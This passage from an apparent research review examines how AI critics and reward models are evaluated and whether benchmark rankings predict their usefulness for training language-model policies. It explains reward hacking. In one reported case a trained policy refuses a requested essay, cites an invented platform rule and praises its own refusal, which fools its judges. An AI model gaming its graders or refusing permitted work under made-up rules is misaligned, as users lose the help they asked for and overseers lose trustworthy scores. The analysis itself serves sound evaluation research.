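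A reminder about the step limit may explain much of that early gain. After step 100, the critic's prompt states how many steps remain and asks the critic to recommend submitting. GLM submitted a patch in 36.0% of its runs without a critic and 70.4% with the untrained critic, while GPT-OSS-20B's rate rose from 58.4% to 98.8%. These two agents also gained the most from the untrained critic. Sending them a fixed message at step 100, without a critic, would show how much of their improvement comes from the reminder.

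With GPT-OSS-120B, the untrained critic made results worse than having no critic, so the trained critic's gain is 18.0 points over the untrained critic but 14.4 over no critic. The untrained critic may have led the agent to submit too early, since every run ended in a submission but fewer patches touched the right files.

Training helps partly by improving formatting. In a separate analysis of the 8B critic, 43.4% of the untrained model's comments followed the required format, compared with 85.8% after stage one. Almost a fifth of the untrained model's comments contained invented commands, and none did after training.

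Gandhi and colleagues report confidence intervals for the total gains but not for the gains from training. For Qwen3-32B, the interval on the total gain is 2.8 to 8.4 points, which implies that the runs with and without the critic had different outcomes on about 53 tasks. If runs with the trained and untrained critics differ on a similar number of tasks, the interval on the 4.2-point gain from training is roughly 1.4 to 7.0 points. Stage two's 0.6-point gains on GLM and o3-mini are three tasks each, too few to count as evidence.

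Two choices in the experiment probably make the total gains look larger. Each critic's score is the better of two results, one with comments every five steps and one with comments every ten, while the agent alone has only one result. This inflates the gains over no critic more than the differences between critics. The training tasks also came from the same software projects as the test tasks, so the critic could have learnt how those projects are organised. On 300 tasks in other programming languages, the 8B critic still added 2.0 points, or six tasks, for each of the two Qwen agents, but that test didn't include an untrained critic.

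Claude Opus 4.6, prompted with the same high-level instructions, is a much better critic than the trained 4B model. It raises Qwen3-32B to 26.8% and Qwen3-Next to 38.2%. The whole system costs $0.17 to $0.27 per task with Opus and $0.03 to $0.04 with the trained 8B critic. On Qwen3-Next, the 8B critic lowers the total cost from $0.08 because the agent needs fewer steps, so extra computation can't explain the gain there.

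### When the critic supplies the answer

Gandhi and colleagues used Opus as the critic and measured how much of the solution the agent copied from its comments. When they allowed Opus to give detailed advice, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 26.8% to 40.6%. In a sample of 50 tasks with comments every five steps, the agent copied more than 30% of its final patch from the critic in 23 cases with detailed advice and in one case with high-level advice. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to this copying.

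The solver baseline supports the same conclusion. In the results that Rahman and colleagues used for their selection test, Opus passed 75.6% of the same benchmark with a single attempt. The agent software may differ, but the gap is so wide that a developer with access to Opus would probably get better results by giving it the task directly.

Counting copied lines misses paraphrases and pointers. One published comment from the trained critic gives the file and line number of the fault, although the critic's prompt forbids telling the agent where to look. That is much less than a full solution but more than advice on strategy. Another result suggests that small critics can supply few solutions. An 8B critic trained on Opus's detailed comments did slightly worse than one trained on high-level comments, at 12.6% against 13.8% with Qwen3-32B and 24.6% against 25.2% with Qwen3-Next. A solver baseline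 for the 8B model would test this directly.

For questions with short answers, the tester can show another model only the critique and ask it for the final answer. If the model often succeeds, the critique contains the answer. The tester can also delete answers, numbers and code from the critique and run the revision again. A large drop in accuracy suggests leakage but doesn't prove it, because the deleted parts may include a legitimate reference to a faulty line.

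Leakage could also explain a result from Jin and colleagues. When a wrong draft became right after a critique, they gave that critique to every draft of the same question, and reached 92.4% on GPQA at pass@16. They suggest that good critiques generalise across drafts, but a critique that names the correct option would transfer just as well.

On a multiple-choice question with four options, telling a generator only that its answer is wrong removes one option and raises its chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%. A critic that has seen the correctness label, or the official score as in ECHO, can therefore help without finding any mistake.

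### Correct answers revised into wrong ones

Suppose a share *p* of drafts is correct. Revision repairs a share *r* of the wrong drafts and breaks a share *h* of the correct ones. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta=(1-p)\,r-p\,h$$

If 90% of drafts are correct, repairing 30% of the wrong ones raises accuracy by three percentage points, but breaking one in thirty of the correct ones cancels that gain. The same critic can therefore improve a weak generator's accuracy and reduce a stronger one's, because more of the stronger generator's drafts are already correct and revision can only leave them correct or break them.

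The tester should report *r* and *h* separately, both for revision with the critic and for fresh resampling. If a generator solves a question half the time, resampling will replace half of its correct drafts with wrong answers, even without a critic. Across many questions, the repairs and breakages from resampling cancel out on average, so a useful critic has to produce more repairs than breakages.

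Xi and colleagues found that a critic's training reward affects both how many wrong drafts it repairs and how many correct ones it breaks. When they rewarded only correct revised answers, the critic broke fewer correct drafts but did not learn to repair many more wrong ones. When they gave a reward of 1 for repairing a wrong draft and only 0.2 for keeping a correct one, it repaired more but still led the generator to change correct answers, so they added a separate reward for judging the draft correctly. Fine-tuning alone could reduce overall accuracy. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice maths questions, the fine-tuned critic lowered the 7B generator's accuracy from 63.4% to 59.5%.

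Some experiments use the answer key to revise only wrong drafts, so that revision can't spoil correct ones. All the critics that Xi and colleagues tested did better under this rule. But resampling only the wrong drafts, without a critique, reaches pass@2. Such experiments should therefore use pass@2 as the baseline, because comparing the results with the original drafts greatly overstates the critic's contribution.

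A reviser can make a draft worse even when the critique isn't misleading. Yang and colleagues examined 50 cases in which their smallest reviser had made a 32B model's draft worse. In 41 of them, human raters judged that the critique was not misleading, but the reviser had changed correct parts of the draft while trying to follow it. Given the same drafts and critiques, the 32B reviser did better in all 50 cases. A comparison of two critics' harm rates should therefore use the same reviser for both.

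Advice can also become harmful as the generator changes. When Li and colleagues trained a 4B agent on SciWorld with the critic frozen at its starting point, the agent scored 68.6. The same agent scored 79.1 when trained without a critic and 82.9 when the critic kept learning alongside it. Li and colleagues suspect that the frozen critic's comments no longer matched the agent's mistakes and that the agent relied on them too heavily.

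## Training with the critic's scores: does the isolated ranking hold?

A frozen critic can become poorly matched to an agent that keeps learning, as Li and colleagues found on SciWorld. Training on a critic's scores carries a similar risk. The generator being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the critic scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. After enough updates, the critic may be scoring responses unlike any in its isolated test.

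### How training finds a critic's errors

Suppose critic A makes only small errors on ordinary responses but greatly overrates one odd kind of response, which the starting policy writes once in 10,000 attempts. Critic B makes larger errors on ordinary responses but has no such weakness. On a test of 1,000 responses, A will probably win, because the odd kind has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the test.

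Training can reverse that result. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score as the policy moves away from its starting point. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions of the policy give to each response. The policy with the best balance of score and penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

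where *π*₀ is the starting policy, *r* is the critic's score for response *y* to prompt *x*, and *β* is the weight of the penalty. With *β* at 0.1, a response that critic A scores one point above all others becomes *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to them. The policy would then write the odd response in about 69% of attempts. Researchers call this reward hacking: the policy's score rises because of the critic's errors, while its responses get no better.

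A critic can select well and still fail in training, because selecting from a pool exploits those errors much less than training does. Picking the best of 16 samples can raise the odd response's share from 1 in 10,000 to at most 16 in 10,000, since that response can win only when it is among the 16 samples.

Other errors matter less in training than on a labelled test. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and compares their scores with each other:

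$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Training makes response *i* more likely when *A* is positive and less likely when it is negative. If the critic overrates every response in the group by the same amount, the error cancels. If the critic gives every response the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even if the score is accurate.

### What a training comparison has to hold fixed

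Each critic should train a copy of the same starting policy, on the same prompts and for the same number of updates. The number of updates matters because a policy can improve for a while before it starts to exploit the critic. Reporting only the best checkpoint of each run hides the later decline, so the tester should publish the whole training curve and use separate prompts to choose checkpoints.

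Equal tuning effort is harder to arrange. In the formula for the best policy, multiplying a critic's scores by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight *β* by ten, so the same *β* penalizes the policy more or less strongly, relative to the scores, depending on the reward model's score range. The tester can put the scores on a common scale or try the same number of penalty weights and learning rates with every critic.

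The final evaluator, like the labels in an isolated test, has to be independent of all the critics, so it can't be a model that labelled any critic's training data. Someone should also read a sample of the trained policy's responses.

The starting policy is the minimum baseline. Comparing against a policy trained on scores from the critic's untrained counterpart shows how much the critic's own training added. Both comparisons need repeated training runs, because the results of two runs with identical settings can differ by a point or more.

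### RewardBench 2: selection and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested how well scores on their benchmark predict a reward model's usefulness for selection and for training. For selection, an 8B Tülu model at the SFT stage wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests, including maths, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then picked the response it rated best. A reward model's average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average result of its picks.

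This correlation is strong, but it comes from a single generator and from reward models that range from very poor to very good, and that wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger generators but rejected them because too many of the 16 responses were right. The benchmark may therefore be worse at predicting how well a reward model selects from a strong model's outputs.

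The training experiments used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, with 17 reward models. Every run started from the same Tülu checkpoint and used prompts from Tülu's preference dataset. That checkpoint averages 54.1 on nine tests. The table's selection and PPO columns average different sets of tests, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
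|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, training data includes Tülu's | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on Tülu, Skywork's data only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

Within the first group, benchmark scores span 19 points but results after PPO span 1.2 points, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. Across all 17 reward models, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.72 between benchmark score and PPO result. The correlation falls to about 0.21 without one deliberately bad reward model that scored 6.1.

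The three reward models built on Llama Instruct rank highest both on the benchmark and at selection, yet they barely improve the policy. One of them shares its training data, learning rate and number of epochs with two reward models built on Tülu. It scores 69.4 on the benchmark, compared with 60.0 and 59.1 for the Tülu models, but the policy trained with it scores 56.4, compared with 59.5 and 60.3 for the policies trained with them.

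Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should come from the same lineage. Sharing a base model is not enough. Tülu and Llama Instruct are both built on the same base Llama model but still count as a mismatch, which a developer who checked only the family name would miss. Reducing the KL penalty did not close the gap.

Because every policy was Tülu, the experiment can't distinguish a mismatch between policy and reward model from a general weakness of the Llama-based reward models as training signals. If mismatch is the cause, the ranking should reverse when the same reward models are run with a Llama Instruct policy. Reward models are also known to tend to score responses from their own lineage higher, which may contribute, but no run isolates this effect.

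The scores after PPO come from the best intermediate checkpoint over a variety of settings. They measure each policy's peak quality but provide little evidence of how long training could safely continue.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had already compared trained policies with people as the final evaluators. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, combines 16,038 human preferences with 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check. The preferences come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models' answers.

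To find out which of the benchmark's measures predict success in training, they used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. The response a reward model scored highest became its "chosen" one. The "rejected" response came from a random lower rank, which was the same for every reward model. They then trained each copy on its reward model's pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

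The trained policies ran on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and received 12,190 votes. The ratings below are on the Elo scale, where a lead of 38 points means voters would prefer the higher-rated model about 55% of the time.

| Reward model | Accuracy on checkable answers | Policy's rating from human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
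| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced policies no better than the original. Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. The largest came last, and InternLM2's 7B version beat its 20B version by 31 points, although the 20B version is more accurate on checkable answers.

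Frick and colleagues report that accuracy on individual human preferences was the best predictor of the final ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. Using each reward model's weaker categories instead of its average raised the correlation to about 0.80, and they suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one domain. On the checkable prompts, accuracy and a related measure of how well scores separate right from wrong responses predicted the ratings best, and maths was the most informative subject. A reward model's ability to rank whole language models had almost no predictive value. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings of these policies.

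With only nine reward models, the usual 95% interval around the correlation of 0.77 is wide, running from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures and categories on the same nine results, so the best one will look somewhat better than it is. The human preference measure probably also benefited because the votes used to measure accuracy came from the same website as the votes on the final policies.

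The experiment is also a weak test of reward hacking, because every reward model scored responses from the original Llama and none scored what its own policy wrote later. In that respect, it resembles selecting from a fixed pool and then training for one round. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require other qualities in a reward model.

### Critics that learn from a gold judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran the optimisation for much longer. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge, treating its scores as correct. They then used its ratings of responses, from 0 to 9, to train smaller critics built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning critics learnt to give a score directly. The reasoning critics, which had at most 8 billion parameters,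 first learnt to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and were then trained further with reinforcement learning.

Policies trained with GRPO on each critic's scores for up to 1,200 updates, using prompts outside the critics' training data. The gold judge then scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning critics eventually reached the maximum score from their own critic. Their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then fell, whatever the critic's size. Larger critics delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall at any of four weights. With the 4B and 8B reasoning critics, policies' scores from the gold judge kept rising, especially after 700 to 1,000 updates.

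Agreement with the gold judge on fixed responses did not predict this split. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Critic | Agreement on fixed responses | Gold judge's score for the final policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.72 | low |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning | 89.34 | high |
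| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.82 | low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning | 85.94 | high |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | low |

The critic with the highest agreement produced policies that failed, while a 4B critic whose agreement was almost four points lower produced policies that the gold judge rated highly. The two 4B critics differed by less than a point on the isolated test but had opposite results in training.

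Liu and colleagues also trained policies with the untrained version of the 4B critic. That critic's scores for the policies rose quickly, but the gold judge's scores improved only to a limited extent, so most of the gold-score improvement with the trained critic came from the critic's training.

The high scores came from reward hacking. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from a Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning critic and found the same trick in all of them. For example, when asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, the policy refused, cited an invented platform rule against such essays, marked the response as finished, and added a note praising the refusal. The gold judge accepted the rule and gave the response 9 out of 9, although its prompt warned about responses designed to win a high score.

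The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for Arena-Hard, which was not used in training. The policy scored 89.6% on the test's creative-writing part, just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but only 39.1% on harder practical prompts. A similar policy, trained with a critic that compares responses in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning critics are much more effective under the gold judge's evaluation, and that access to its reasoning is essential. Their results support this for the gold judge's scores, but the high-scoring policy is useless to a user who wanted an essay. By imitating the gold judge's reasoning, the critics may have acquired its blind spots as well as its standards, so that a trick that worked on the critic also worked on the gold judge. Reading the responses exposed the problem. Adding a second model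 as evaluator would not have been enough, since GPT-4.1's verdicts suggest that other models share some of those blind spots.

### Finer ratings and fewer ties

A critic can also become more useful in training without becoming more accurate. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the critic's model fixed and changed only whether it gave a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10 for each criterion in a rubric. They used these judgments to train two small policies on medical and scientific questions, then scored the policies with a separate grader, GPT-OSS-120B. They measured the critic's accuracy in each format on responses collected during training, using the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct labels.

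| Critic | Ratings trained the better policy | Ratings were more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3 of 8 comparisons | 3 of 4 settings |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7 of 8 comparisons | 0 of 4 settings |

Ratings helped most with the critic whose accuracy they reduced. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to ties between rewards. Suppose six of eight responses get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. Then 15 of the 28 possible pairs tie, and GRPO treats the six top responses the same. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings, and in seven they reduced the share of groups in which every response got the same reward. The continuous scores that Kwok and colleagues used for selection had the same advantage.

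The gains are small. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings improved the policies' average score by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The eight comparisons come from only four pairs of training conditions, because each policy was scored on two tests. Across both critics, ratings won 10 of 16 comparisons, and the chance of winning at least 10 would be 23% if each were a coin flip. The final grader is also the model that Liu and colleagues used as their gold judge, so the highest-scoring responses would be worth checking by hand.

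Accuracy was a better guide to the other choices Zhang and colleagues tested. Judging all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and produced the worse policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. Asking for the verdict before the written critique gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings and the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons.

### The case for isolated tests

An isolated test that fixes the inputs, prompts and scoring rules can show that a difference in judgement comes from the critic. It can't by itself show how useful the critic is in training, which also depends on the policy, the training prompts, the algorithm and the number of updates. The Llama-based reward models were worse for training a Tülu policy, but that doesn't change the finding that they were better at judging the benchmark's responses.

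The most obvious reason to keep isolated tests is that they take much less compute than training. Malik and colleagues needed about 30 GPU-hours to run their benchmark on 160 models. One PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, which is enough to benchmark about 4,000 models. Liu and colleagues trained one policy with a reasoning critic for about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, half of them reserved for the critic. Few developers have the compute to repeat such runs for every critic, data mix and random seed.

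Isolated tests are also easier to repeat. Anyone can give a new critic the same responses that earlier critics judged and compare the results item by item. Frick and colleagues collected human votes in one week of 2024 from a particular group of users comparing a particular set of policies. A later vote would not reproduce those conditions.

Isolated tests also help diagnose why a policy has stopped improving. The critic may have poor judgement, too many ties or an exploitable error, or the policy's learning rate may be wrong. A tester can check the critic for these faults directly by running it on fixed responses. Zhang and colleagues did this and found that their 3B critic was more lenient when it judged many criteria at once, especially towards criteria early in the list.

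The fixed responses should include some from policies in training. A tester can save outputs from several stages of a run, have people label them, and add them to the test for the next critic. The invented refusals that Liu and colleagues found would make good test items, since a critic that rewards them is unsafe to train on even if it does well on the other items. Such a test covers only the tricks that earlier policies learned, and a new policy may learn others.

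Isolated tests work best as a filter before training. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, the three reward models with very low scores all trained worse policies than the nine well-matched ones, while differences among the good scores predicted little about the resulting policies. A developer can therefore reject clearly weak critics without training policies on them, then train policies with the few that remain. If the strongest critic comes from a different lineage than the policy, Malik and colleagues recommend reusing its training recipe on a checkpoint from the policy's lineage.
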